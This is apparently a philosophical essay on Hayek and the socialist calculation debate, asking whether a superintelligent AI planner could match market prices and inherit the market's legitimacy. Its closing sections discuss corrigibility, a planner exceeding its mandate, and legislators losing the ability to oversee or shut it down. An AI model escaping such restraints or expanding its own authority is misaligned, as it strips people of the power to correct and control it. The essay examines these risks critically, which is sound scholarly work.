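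Iris Marion Young went further than Rawls in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). She describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her apartment because a developer is converting the building. Sandy can't afford anything near her work, needs a car to live further out, and then can't raise the deposit on the apartment she finds. Everyone she deals with follows the rules, and some are kind to her, but she and her children face homelessness. Young calls this a structural injustice, in which many people acting in accepted ways together put a group at risk of losing something essential while others benefit.

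Hayek asks who has been unjust, and Young answers that perhaps nobody has. She separates blame for past actions from a shared responsibility to change the arrangements people take part in. Hayek would have called Sandy unlucky. The disagreement is partly about a word, but the word affects what Sandy can ask for. Her neighbours' help is generous if she is merely unlucky, but if she suffers an injustice, she can demand a change as something they owe her, and "no one chose this" isn't an adequate reply.

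### Impartiality through ignorance

Hayek also had a reason to value ignorance in the people who make the rules. In chapter VI of *The Road to Serfdom*, he compared general laws to signposts and a planner's decisions to orders about which road to take. The people who put up a signpost don't know which travelers will use it or where those travelers are going. A planner who decides how many pigs farmers should raise, or how many buses should run, has to weigh the interests of particular people and groups against each other.

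Hayek concluded that lawmakers can be impartial only because they can't foresee exactly whom they will help. To be impartial, he wrote, means "to have no answer to certain questions", the kind that people settle by tossing a coin. If the state could foresee everything precisely, it could hardly do anything and remain impartial, because every law would be a decision to benefit some known people at the expense of others. In 1960 he found support in the eighteenth-century writer William Paley, who wanted one group to make the laws and another to apply them. Paley feared that lawmakers who knew which parties a law would affect would inevitably favor one side.

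A law on notice periods shows what Paley was worried about. If members of parliament vote to require mills to give workers three months' notice before closing, they probably don't know which mills will close in the next twenty years. But if everyone knows at the time of the vote that a mill owned by a minister's brother is about to close, the members know that their decision will affect his finances.

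Ignorance can't be the only way to be impartial, though. An examiner can mark her neighbour's essay fairly by giving it the mark she would have given a stranger's. Universities hide the names anyway, because it is hard for anyone, including the examiner, to be sure that she has done this. Ignorance is a safeguard that doesn't depend on trusting her character.

Hayek gave a better reason why a planner needs more than good character. An examiner knows what she is looking for, but a planner must choose between higher wages for nurses and more services for the sick, or between milk for children and better pay for farm workers. Hayek argued that no general principle of fairness settles such questions, and that only a complete ranking of everyone's wants could. A well-informed and honest planner could give equal weight to everyone's interests and still have to decide which purposes matter more.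 Setting general rules doesn't require that decision, just as putting up a signpost doesn't require deciding which journeys are worth making.

Real lawmakers foresee a good deal, which weakens this argument. Hayek accepted that factory laws and building regulations immediately affect identifiable people. He thought such laws acceptable as long as those effects weren't the reason for passing them, but admitted that this distinction blurs in practice. Better forecasts would blur it further. Lawmakers can deliberately restore some of their ignorance, for instance by passing a law that takes effect only in ten years, but not in an emergency.

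### Do people bear unchosen losses more easily?

Hayek also claimed, in chapter VIII of *The Road to Serfdom*, that inequality is "undoubtedly more readily borne", and damages a person's dignity less, when impersonal forces cause it. A firm that tells the loom repairer it has no vacancy doesn't insult her, since another firm may have one. In a planned society, officials would decide whether she was of any use, and how much. But when every firm turns her away, the refusals start to resemble a single judgment, and Hayek conceded that long periods of mass unemployment may have much the same effect on many people.

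Sally Blount tested something close to the psychological claim with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers a way to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers typically offer 30% to 40%, and an equal split is often the most common offer. Responders typically reject offers below about 25%. If they cared only about money, they would accept any positive amount. A responder who rejects $1.50 out of $10 gives up that money to deprive the proposer of $8.50.

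Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, compared offers from people with offers from a chance device. Responders were more willing to accept a small offer from the device. The money was the same either way, so they can't have been objecting only to having less than the other player. This supports Hayek, because they seem to have been punishing someone for treating them unfairly, and there is no point in punishing a chance device.

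But a random draw, unlike a human proposer, also gives each player the same chance of getting the large share. Later experimenters found that people considered an unequal result from a fair lottery about as acceptable as an equal one. Perhaps Blount's responders accepted small offers because the procedure treated them equally rather than because it lacked a will. A market doesn't give everyone an equal chance, as Hayek acknowledged, so a better test would use a device that the players knew was biased against one of them. These games also involve only a few dollars, and losing that to a random number is much easier than losing an occupation after fifteen years.

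Evidence on shopping is less favourable to Hayek. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) used telephone surveys to ask people whether various decisions by firms were fair. In their best-known question, a hardware store that has been selling snow shovels for $15 raises the price to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. According to McGraw Hill's *Ethical dilemmas*, a teaching exercise adapted from the surveys, 82% called this unfair and 18% acceptable. In another question, a store that has sold out of a popular doll finds one more a week before Christmas and auctions it to the highest bidder, which 74% called unfair.

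Both sellers raised the price of something scarce, as the tin sellers did when the mine failed, and most people blamed the shopkeeper. If Hayek's claim depends on people seeing price changes as the work of impersonal forces, it fails in shops, where people most often encounter prices.

People did not object to every price rise. Kwak, a blogger, notes that most survey respondents accepted it when a grocer passed on a higher wholesale price, but not when he raised his price because there was a general shortage and he had the only shipment. Kahneman and colleagues found that people accept a firm raising prices or cutting wages to protect its profits, but not to take advantage of a change in demand. The loom repairer might therefore accept a lower wage if the mill was losing money, but be furious if the owner cut it because the other mills had closed and she had nowhere else to go. Market conditions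 led to the cut in both cases. People seem to be angered when someone gains from their weakness and could have left things alone. This fits Hayek's view that intentions matter, but it also shows that people see intentions in ordinary market transactions, where he mostly did not.

People's sense of what is fair also depends on what they are used to. In experiments that Herz and Taubinsky published in 2018, buyers who were used to high market prices were more likely to consider high prices fair than buyers who were used to low ones. Similarly, employees who were used to high wages were more likely to see low wages as unfair. This fits Danzig's report that objections to markets faded with familiarity. People might get used to a planner's decisions in the same way.

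Recent experiments have replaced the chance device with an algorithm. In "Ruled by Robots" (2024), Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan let participants in an online experiment choose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute income among them. Most chose the algorithm, but they judged the decisions more favourably when a person had made them, and they reacted badly to decisions that fitted no recognizable idea of fairness. Unlike a roulette wheel, an algorithm can follow a principle, and these participants apparently expected it to. Their reactions suggest that removing the human from a decision isn't enough to make people accept the result as bad luck.

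Hayek had become less confident by 1976. In *The Mirage of Social Justice* he observed that ordinary people rarely resent the huge incomes of boxers and film stars, but do resent those of speculators, whose usefulness they don't understand. He also thought employees on fixed wages were more likely than farmers or merchants to believe that some human power sets incomes and should set them by merit. He called it "a real dilemma" whether to teach the young that effort brings success. The belief is partly false, but he wasn't sure that most people would tolerate rewards that depend partly on chance if they didn't hold it. If his doubt was justified, many people accept the market because they think it gives them what they deserve, and would accept it less readily if they understood that no one had chosen the outcome.

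## Could a superintelligent planner do what prices do?

If every workable economy sometimes wiped out people's trades for reasons nobody could trace, the loom repairer could ask for help, but asking for a different kind of economy would make little sense. Part of Hayek's defence of the market depends on this. He asked people to accept outcomes they could not understand because he thought no planner could coordinate so many people as well as the market does. If a planner could coordinate people as well as prices do, a workable economy would no longer require the market's opacity, and she could reasonably ask why she should still accept it. The precedent argument also works only if the planner is capable, since one that left the shops empty would not be asking people to accept anything comparable to the market's results, but even a capable planner would still need a right to rule.

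To do what prices do, a planner would have to find out how scarce each thing is compared with the uses people have for it, and then get people to act on that information.

### Lange's planning board

Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone showed that a system of simultaneous equations could describe the prices that would balance supply and demand in a socialist economy. Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of such equations in practice. *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (Lange, 1936) proposed a planning board that would not need to solve them. The board would start with any set of prices, then raise the price of whatever runs short and lower the price of whatever piles up until supply matches demand.

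Suppose state kilns make 60 truckloads of bricks a week, and at a price of *p* zlotys builders order 120 − 2*p*. At 20 zlotys they order 80, which is 20 more than the kilns make. If the board adds one zloty for every four missing truckloads, the price rises to 25, then 27.5, then 28.75, and approaches 30, where orders equal output. The board never has to learn what anyone is building. But if it adds one zloty for every missing truckload, the price jumps to 40, orders fall to 40, and the board cuts the price back to 20. The price can alternate between 20 and 40 forever. Lange later acknowledged that he had assumed the procedure would arrive at the right prices.

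Near the end of his life, Lange thought computers had made the procedure unnecessary. In *The Computer and the Market*, published in 1967, after his death, he wrote that his answer to Hayek and Robbins would now be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age". It worked slowly, and its prices swung about, making some people richer and others poorer with each swing. A computer can try out prices before anyone trades at them. The final prices might still make the loom repairer's skill worthless, but she would not be harmed by wrong prices along the way.

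Lange wanted to keep part of the market. He accepted that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and he expected consumers to go on buying in shops, where sales would show whether the computer's forecasts were right. He trusted current prices least as a guide to long-term investment, because investment changes the conditions they reflect. For example, he pointed out that nobody wanted a television set until there was an industry making them.

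In *Socialist Calculation* (1940), Hayek wrote as if the debate had moved past the idea of a planning authority calculating values mathematically. Lange revived the idea because computing machines had improved. But a fast machine helps only with equations whose numbers someone has already collected, and Soviet history offers some evidence that planners needed more than speed. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* recounts that Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, which alarmed Washington enough for the CIA to set up a task force. Carl Benedikt Frey, writing for the IMF (2025), notes that the Soviet Union collapsed just as the computer revolution took off. He blames its institutions, since Moscow officials directed all the research at Zelenograd, the Soviet answer to Silicon Valley, while inventors in California moved between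 start-ups that were trying different things. This is the history of one country with computers that were weak by present standards, so it can't show what a far more capable planner would achieve.

### Would the planner need prices too?

Hayek thought even a single mind in charge of everything would need a numerical index of value for each resource, because otherwise it would have to retrace every connection between ends and means whenever it made a small adjustment. Economists call such an index a shadow price, the amount by which one more unit of a resource would improve the plan. If another tonne of steel would let the planner roof a clinic, which it values at 3 points, the shadow price of steel is at least 3, and the planner should put off a bridge that would yield only 2 points per tonne.

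A planner can calculate shadow prices without anyone buying or selling, but someone has to decide what the plan should maximize. Lange suggested the growth of national income. A planner that also gave weight to leisure or clean rivers would calculate a different shadow price for the same steel. Market prices depend instead on what people are willing to pay, and therefore on how much money they have. A planner could therefore pursue its own objective with perfect efficiency and still not do what prices do. To serve the purposes of the people it governs, it would have to find out what they are and how they change, which is again the problem of dispersed knowledge.

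### A model in which AI favours the centre

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI could move much of this knowledge to a central decision-maker. They use a standard economic theory of why firms own what they own. A café chain, for example, has a headquarters and local managers, and each manager can make efforts that no contract could specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Headquarters and the managers bargain over the proceeds afterwards. A manager who owns her café could carry on alone if the bargaining failed, so she gets a better deal, which gives her a reason to make the effort. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether the whole chain does better when headquarters owns the cafés or when the managers do.

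Headquarters can coordinate cafés with fewer lines of communication. Ten cafés need 90 lines to keep one another informed (counting each direction separately), while a hub needs ten. In the model, the gain from coordination, λ, is the factor by which the return on effort rises when headquarters directs a café's assets together with others. If λ is 1.3, the return is 30% higher. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the return that a manager could obtain without headquarters, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

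Now suppose that only the manager can hold the knowledge of what to bake. She should then own the oven, because it is useless without that knowledge, and giving it to headquarters would weaken her incentives without improving headquarters' own. This is a formal version of Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the man on the spot, and it holds in the model however large the gains from coordination would otherwise be.

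AI changes the result by making the knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to systems that digitize old records, use the traces skilled workers leave to learn skills people can't put into words, and find patterns no person could have listed. A shopkeeper may once have known better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now get this from sales data. If headquarters can own such knowledge as well as physical assets like the oven, the advantages of coordination return.

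Headquarters must also be able to use what it receives. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as few as 60 bits a second. In the model there are *N* local units, and headquarters can process *K* of them at a time. Central ownership produces more if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Multiplying both sides by *K* makes the comparison easier to see. Under central ownership, the *K* units that headquarters can process each contribute λ. Under local ownership, all *N* units contribute 1 each, and the term containing α adds an amount for the manager's ability to stand alone.

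With ten cafés and α at 0.2, the second bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. If headquarters can process information from only two cafés, coordination must multiply the return on effort by about 6.2 before central ownership is sure to win. If it can process information from all ten, a factor of about 1.24 is enough. Better information processing alone therefore turns a nearly hopeless case for centralization into a fairly easy one.

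The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can still be more efficient below the threshold, for instance if headquarters' own contribution is especially valuable. The model also assumes that managers are alike and that λ is the same whichever units headquarters combines. In the comparison, a centrally owned café contributes nothing if headquarters can't process it, which partly explains why the threshold is so high when *K* is 2. A sensible headquarters would probably leave that café's manager alone. The formula shows the direction of AI's effect, but it doesn't give values of λ or α for any real firm.

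As evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite the cookie chain Mrs. Fields, which in the 1980s used a central computer system to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. They also report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. This rise fits their theory, but most of it came before the AI systems they have in mind, and private equity firms also contributed by buying up small businesses. They acknowledge that past trends need not predict what more powerful AI will do.

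Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe forces that could keep decisions local. People may stay better at handling rare cases with little data and at reading facial expressions. A rover on Mars has to act on its own because signals from Earth take minutes to arrive. Laws may require a human to decide, and people may want a human judge. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though they think local decisions may do better in turbulent periods.

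The same paper that makes centralization look more efficient also gives political reasons to fear it. Large firms can lobby more effectively, and firms whose AI selects and summarizes the news can influence what citizens believe. If people expect machines to make important decisions, they may also invest less in their own education, which could weaken democracy over time.

### From a café chain to an economy

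Brynjolfsson and Hitzig intend their argument to apply to whole economies, but their model is a theory of the firm. A café chain can tell whether it has created a surplus because it buys beans and sells coffee at market prices. A planner that owned every café, roaster and coffee farm would have no outside price for beans. The parties in the model also agree at the start on who will own what, but people under a planner might never get to make that agreement.

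The size of the economy also matters. With a million units and α still at 0.2, a planner that can process a thousand units at a time would need λ to be about 1,200. Its capacity would have to grow roughly in step with the economy. An AI might manage that, but successfully running a chain of ten cafés would be poor evidence that it could.

The argument reached a wider public in 2026. *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), published by the Dutch pension investor APG, reports that the *Financial Times* columnist Martin Sandbu asked whether AI undermines the strongest argument against a centrally planned economy. The Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026) quotes a passage from the same newspaper claiming that a "super-AI" with access to our devices' records of every transaction "would surely bury Hayek".

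The planner could learn a great deal on its first day from records of what people had bought at market prices. But if it then assigned goods instead of selling them, people would stop producing this data, and the old records would gradually go out of date. To keep getting such data, the planner would have to let people go on spending money in shops, as Lange proposed.

The economist Saifedean Ammous gave a different answer to the *Financial Times* passage. He thinks that Mises was right to blame the absence of property rights and Hayek wrong to blame a lack of knowledge, so no amount of data would help. Hayek didn't require ownership, since his single mind could calculate values without owning anything if it had the facts. But ownership does take resources away from people who use them badly, which calculation can't do. An owner who keeps misjudging what people want runs out of money and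 others take over her resources, while a planner that does the same stays in charge unless someone has the power to remove it.

The AI company Thinking Machines took Hayek's side. It wrote that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting, and because the people who acquired it through their work keep it private, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report of 16 July 2026. It thought that gathering knowledge for a centralized AI would run into the same difficulty. The economist Donald Boudreaux, who quotes the report on his blog (DBx 2026), added that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig would agree that intelligence alone isn't enough, but they differ from the company over whether knowledge that is tacit and local today will stay that way.

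### Can a planner collect knowledge that doesn't exist yet?

Some economists think this dispute about transferring knowledge starts from a mistake. *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (Boettke and Candela, 2023) argues that better computation cannot replace the discovery that takes place through competition. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Hayek likewise treats much of what market participants know as a product of trading, so a planner could not collect it beforehand. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (Huerta de Soto, 2014) adds that people can't create the necessary information without private ownership and free enterprise.

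A baker wonders whether the families on her street would pay an extra £1 for bread delivered at six in the morning. The families have never thought about it, so there is no answer yet for a sensor or survey to extract. She buys a van to find out, and loses her savings if she is wrong. On this view, an entrepreneur contributes a guess about something not in any data, so an AI that copied everything entrepreneurs had done so far would still not be doing their job.

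The example shows that a planner couldn't succeed merely by gathering information, but it leaves open whether a planner could make discoveries. A superintelligent planner could send vans to 500 streets at once, charge different prices and have the results within days. It might well learn faster than the baker, and it could try ideas that no bank would lend for. In *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood reject the conclusion that huge advances in computing make no difference to socialist planning. They seem to be right on this point, since planners can discover more if experiments become easier to run.

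The planner would find it harder to reproduce the variety of people who decide which experiments to run. The baker needs only one lender or her own savings, and she can go ahead even if every expert thinks her idea is bad. If a single planner judges an idea worthless, nobody tries it, and the planner never finds out whether it was wrong. A wise planner would set aside resources for ideas it thinks are bad. But the more it lets other people choose those ideas, keep the gains and bear the losses, the closer it comes to running a market. The discovery argument is therefore strongest against a planner that makes all the decisions itself, and much weaker against one that lets people try ideas it rejects.

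### A simulation that the planner wins

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two markets in artificial economies, each with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner received information about demand that was off by about 3% on average, and calculated how much each sector had to produce for consumers and for the other sectors.

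That calculation is easy to follow with two goods. If a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, then supplying 95 tonnes of steel to users requires producing 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal. The mines use the other five tonnes of steel.

In the market, firms supplied more when they expected a higher profit margin, and prices responded to shortages over ten rounds. A "meta-market" had smoother prices and more hedging against shortages. A separate program then scored all three (lower is better) on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and violations of rights, using 25 sets of weights.

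| | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss in ten training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average loss in five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Unmet essential demand in a fuel crisis | 0.077 | 0.781 | 0.672 |

The planner beat the meta-market in every economy and with every set of weights. A search program looked for conditions that would reverse the result, such as cyberattacks combined with transport failures, and found none. It came closest to a reversal when production capacity was short.

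Fernández Salguero's own criticism of the benchmark is severe. The program assigned firms to sectors at random and never let them move or new ones enter, so in a representative economy 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm at all. In a real market, a shortage in an empty sector would give somebody a reason to open a factory there. The planner also had information about the technology connecting the sectors, which the firms didn't use. It had a rule for protecting essential supplies, while the markets had no emergency reserves or rationing. The program also fixed the planner's rights violations at zero, so no test could have found any.

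An accounting error also favoured the planner. The scoring program counted everything the planner produced as available to consumers, including what other sectors needed as inputs. In the steel example, the planner would get credit for 100 tonnes although only 95 could reach users.

The simulation's regional units made no decisions, so despite the paper's title, it didn't test polycentric planning, in which several partly independent authorities would share decisions. Fernández Salguero concludes that the benchmark is a prototype and doesn't establish that planning is superior. Its more solid finding is that the program solved a production system of 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second. This supports Lange's later claim that a computer could solve the equations, but doesn't show where the numbers in them would come from.

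### Would people tell the planner the truth?

A canner who expects the planner to ration tin has reason to exaggerate how much she needs. Fernández Salguero's simulation tested this by having people overstate their needs by between 15% and 140%. An audit caught 91% of them, and lying left people worse off on average. But the penalties were heavy, and the auditor already had a fairly good estimate of everyone's true needs that nobody could corrupt, and a planner with such an estimate hardly has to ask people what they need.

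Economists have designed procedures that make honesty worthwhile without such an auditor. Suppose two towns want the same generator, which is worth 8 to the first and 5 to the second. Each reports a value, the higher report wins, and the winner pays the amount the other town reported. If both are honest, the first town gets the generator and pays 5. If the second town reports 9 instead, it wins but pays 8 for a generator worth 5 to it. Neither town can gain by lying alone, but they can gain by colluding. If the second agrees to report zero, the first pays nothing and can share what it saves. The procedure also works only if the towns have money they would rather keep, so it brings back the kind of payments and budgets a planner might have hoped to avoid.

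A superintelligent planner might watch people instead of asking them. Meters can record how much electricity a factory uses, and a camera can count the tins in a warehouse. Once people know these measurements determine next year's allocation, though, some will leave the machines running overnight to get a larger share. The planner could look for that too, but it would then be in a contest with the people it was trying to serve, and its success would depend partly on how closely it could watch them.

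The planner's task gets harder if those people have AI of their own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention a "red queen" problem, in which machines add to the contingencies that other machines have to consider. If ten firms each choose among three responses to a plan, there are 59,049 possible combinations. With twenty firms there are about 3.5 billion. A planner wouldn't have to examine them one by one, because many would lead to much the same result. But as the planner became more capable, other AI systems probably would too, so its ability to predict the economy might not grow as fast as its intelligence. It could ban the other systems or control them itself, but that would make the economy easier to model by taking away people's means of acting independently within it.

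The answer may also differ from one good to another. Electricity is nearly uniform and meters measure it continuously, so a planner could learn a lot about demand without asking anyone. Restaurant meals vary from street to street, and diners often don't know what they want until they see it. If AI could plan electricity well but not restaurants, people could fairly reject the claim that opaque prices are unavoidable for electricity, and still accept that claim for restaurants when a favourite café closes. The loom repairer's industry falls in between. Cotton and machine hours are easy to count, but her mill closed partly because shoppers had started to prefer a different cloth.

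## Which grounds of the market's legitimacy would pass to a planner?

A planner that ran the textile trade as well as prices do would be useful, but the loom repairer could still ask why she had to obey it. Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that when officials defer to algorithms nobody can understand, public decisions can lose legitimacy even while their results improve.

He modelled his argument on one by David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy. Suppose public procedures are legitimate because they tend to reach the right outcomes. Some people recognize those outcomes better than others, so procedures seem more likely to be legitimate if the people who recognize them better decide. Estlund called this the threat of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. He rejected epistocracy because people who must obey a decision also need a justification they can understand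 and could accept.

Danaher considers algorithms instead of experts. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by leaving less room for both. The threat can grow slowly, because people adopt each new system for a good reason, such as speed or accuracy. His small-scale example is an Amazon warehouse. People have usually shelved books with books and films with films, so a new worker could learn the layout. Amazon's algorithm puts each item wherever there is space. The warehouse runs more efficiently, but a worker can't find anything unless the algorithm plots her route.

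She does know what the system is for, but Danaher says that isn't enough when a government uses force. If a tax office picks people to investigate, those people must be able to examine the factors behind the choice, though not every line of code. Telling them only that the system catches more tax evaders would fail to treat them as moral equals.

Danaher also separates hidden decisions from incomprehensible ones. Data collection is hidden when it happens without people's knowledge or consent, and privacy law can restrict it. In 2014, for example, the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store customers' data for up to two years. A decision is incomprehensible when people can't follow the reasoning even if they can read the files. A planner could publish everything it knew about the loom repairer, and she still might not be able to work out why she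 had to move.

Danaher's demand for comprehension applies to public procedures that issue coercive rules and judgments. A rise in the price of cotton is neither, so the market isn't a direct counterexample to his argument. He does borrow the word "algocracy" from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who places it beside markets and bureaucracies. In Aneesh's scheme, prices shape what people do in a market, regulations in a bureaucracy and algorithms in an algocracy. But the three can be alike in this way and still need different justifications.

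Danaher was writing about officials who rely on software, not about a superintelligent planner, and he set aside the possibility of machines seizing power. He also thought it might be wrong to resist such software, since it could recover unpaid tax and perhaps reduce the bias of human officials. He treated opacity as a drawback that people have to weigh against a system's benefits. Someone who accepts the modest conclusion of the precedent argument can agree with all of this.

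### Two replies to Danaher

In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) weakens Danaher's requirement. He suggests that a lack of comprehension gives us some reason to think a decision less legitimate, but doesn't settle the matter. He then imagines Queen Oona, who tries criminal cases. Ideally she would weigh the evidence and explain her verdict truthfully. In fact she is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost, and she wants to please the nobles. A sage who never explains herself begins to advise Oona, and independent auditors find that the verdicts become more accurate. The auditors then discover that the sage alone would do better still, so Oona defers to the sage whenever the two disagree.

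Chomanski thinks people should welcome each change. He argues that they would accept Oona's verdicts if she had become just as accurate through experience she couldn't put into words, so they should also accept them when the unexplained expertise is someone else's. He adds that real judges aren't very transparent either. In one study of bail hearings, judges said they considered many factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but they mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation.

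The comparison with real judges is fair, and it counts against holding machines to a standard that no court meets. But the story supports the case for a planner less than the case for the sage. Oona is already the judge, so better advice improves her use of a power she has, and Chomanski explicitly leaves the monarchy unquestioned. The auditors can also check her verdicts because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, whereas no such fact determines whether a town should have a mill or a bigger hospital.

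Chomanski also argues that most voters know little about how governments make decisions, with or without algorithms, and so have little to lose. But even a voter who has never read a budget can help to remove the government that wrote it, and voters could lose that power.

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Mikhail Volkov doubts that algorithms have the obligations that opaque rulers violate, and he concludes that critics of algocracy need new grounds for calling it illegitimate.

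A planner differs from a flood, which owes nobody an explanation, because people would build the planner, switch it on and send police to enforce its orders. Those people have obligations whether or not the machine does. Danaher considers the suggestion that the real rulers are the people who design such systems. He replies that the designers may not understand the systems either, and that handing them power would only bring back rule by experts. If the planner's makers could no longer control it, the loom repairer might have nobody to hold to a duty, and it would be strange to count that in the planner's favour.

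### Testing the grounds

The precedent argument's strong conclusion needs the planner to inherit whatever makes the market acceptable, and defenders of the market have offered several candidates.

Hayek's best-known ground for the market's legitimacy is that it makes good use of dispersed knowledge. Economists dispute whether a planner could do this equally well, but if it could, the ground would pass to it, because using knowledge well does not require many people. But this is a weak ground for obedience. Estlund coined "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that knowing better gives someone the right to command. A doctor may know what her patient should eat, but that does not entitle her to control his diet. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes a similar point about social media platforms, which let far more people publish and organize, though the public still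 questioned why a few companies should make the rules. Abiri is writing about whether people believe that power is rightful, not whether it is, but providing a good service does not settle either question.

The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority offers the most promising ground for a planner's legitimacy. He holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do, as a hiker gets home more safely by obeying a mountain guide. The hiker needn't understand the guide's decisions if she can check his record. Rost (2026) takes this account seriously in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a study of what happens to political theory when rulers far exceed the ruled in ability, but finds a difficulty in it. To check the planner's record, people must compare its results with what would have happened otherwise,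 using measures of success that capture what they value. A planner that far surpassed them might be the only one able to judge the alternatives or the measures. If only the planner can tell whether the loom repairer, after five years in the hospital laundry, would have been better off at the mill, people must partly take its word for its record. So this ground could pass to a planner, but it gives people a reason to follow the planner's advice only as long as they can check the results independently.

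The market also leaves people free to refuse a trade and go elsewhere. This ground doesn't pass to a single planner, because nobody else within its territory has anything to offer. In a market, the loom repairer can turn down the bakery and try the bus company. A planner could let her refuse too, perhaps by offering her ten jobs and forcing none of them on her, but it would have picked all ten. The eccentric employer who would have hired her against everybody's advice has no jobs to give, because the planner controls them. If she refuses everything, she must ask the same planner for food. She could leave for another country if it had a different planner or none, so a planner for one small country would confine her less than a planner for the world.

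Markets usually divide power among many people. Giving that power to a single planner would remove some protection against error. Suppose three grain merchants each serve a third of a country, and each has a 10% chance of badly misjudging the harvest in a given year. If their mistakes are independent, all three misjudge it in one year out of a thousand. A planner with the same skill misjudges it for the whole country in one year out of ten. The average number of people affected is the same in both cases, but when one merchant fails, the others still have grain to sell. Real merchants copy each other, so their mistakes aren't independent, and a superintelligent planner would presumably make fewer mistakes. If it failed one year in a thousand, nationwide failures would be as rare as with the three independent merchants.

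But better forecasting doesn't protect people if the planner misuses its power. Rost suggests that several AI systems with different objectives might check each other. That could help, though systems built in similar ways might share the same faults or cooperate easily. Using several independent planners would also mean giving up the idea of a single planner.

General rules that people know in advance are harder to classify. A planner could announce that it will satisfy as many preferences as possible, and always keep to that aim. The aim is general and public, but almost useless to someone deciding whether to buy a house near the mill. Under contract law, she knows what she mustn't do and can decide the rest herself. But if the cotton harvest is unexpectedly bad, the planner's aim may require her to move by spring, and she could work that out beforehand only by doing the planner's calculations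 herself. This ground therefore passes only to the extent that the planner sets rules instead of deciding individual outcomes.

A planner that made mistakes would have no rivals to show it what it should have done, and it could not go bankrupt. It could review its own decisions quickly, but only by its own standards, so people would have to keep the power to correct it or shut it down. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with such corrections. Rost points out that corrigibility would be odd in a planner that could outwit everyone, because it would have to accept a restraint it could escape.

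Rost compares the planner with the Roman dictator, who held full power in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. But a dictator lived among people who expected him to leave and could punish him if he stayed. Nobody has shown how to build an equally dependable restraint into a machine far more capable than its overseers. The planner would not inherit the market's way of correcting errors, and nobody has yet tested a replacement.

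The remaining ground is the legislature's power to change the rules. A parliament can change contract law, and it could in principle change a planner's aims or take a task away from it. This ground matters more than the others for a right to rule because it gives people a part in making the rules that bind them. Abiri accordingly wants consequential rules for AI to come from institutions that a political community already treats as authoritative. He notes that Meta, which owns Facebook, set up a court-like board to review its decisions on users' posts. He argues that such a board can improve how a company uses its power but can't justify the company having that power.

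A parliament could formally keep this power but lose it in practice. Rost describes how even a planner with a narrow mandate might come to govern nearly everything. Members see it manage the railways well and vote to let it manage the ports too. In a pandemic it successfully acts beyond its mandate, and parliament approves afterwards. Because transport affects housing and housing affects health, nobody can say exactly where its mandate ends. Parliament may eventually have little left to decide, even if every vote was democratic.

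Supervision would weaken at the same time. Legislators can see for themselves whether a central bank has met its inflation target, question its governor and eventually replace him. If the governor explains himself badly, they still have the other two checks. Rost argues that with a planner far more capable than the legislators, all three checks fail together, because each depends on their ability to judge its work. So this ground can pass to the planner only while legislators can assess the planner without relying on what it tells them.

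### Would the planner be a ruling will?

Hayek's case for accepting the losses a market causes rests on no one having chosen them, but a planner seems to choose them. Suppose it compares a plan that sends the loom repairer to the hospital laundry with one that sends the mechanic from the next mill instead. It scores the first at 812.4 and the second at 812.1, so it moves her. If it had given slightly more weight to her parents living nearby, it would have moved the mechanic. In the market, buyers and mill owners made many choices that affected her, but no buyer or owner compared a world in which she kept her trade with one in which she lost it and then imposed the result.

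The planner made a decision even if its data and its aims determined the scores, so that it couldn't have chosen otherwise. A judge who always follows her principles is predictable in the same way, and we still say that she decided the case. The planner's decision depended on what it expected to happen to the loom repairer and on how much that counted. Somebody also decided how much it should count when they set the planner's aims, or at least set up the process through which it acquired them.

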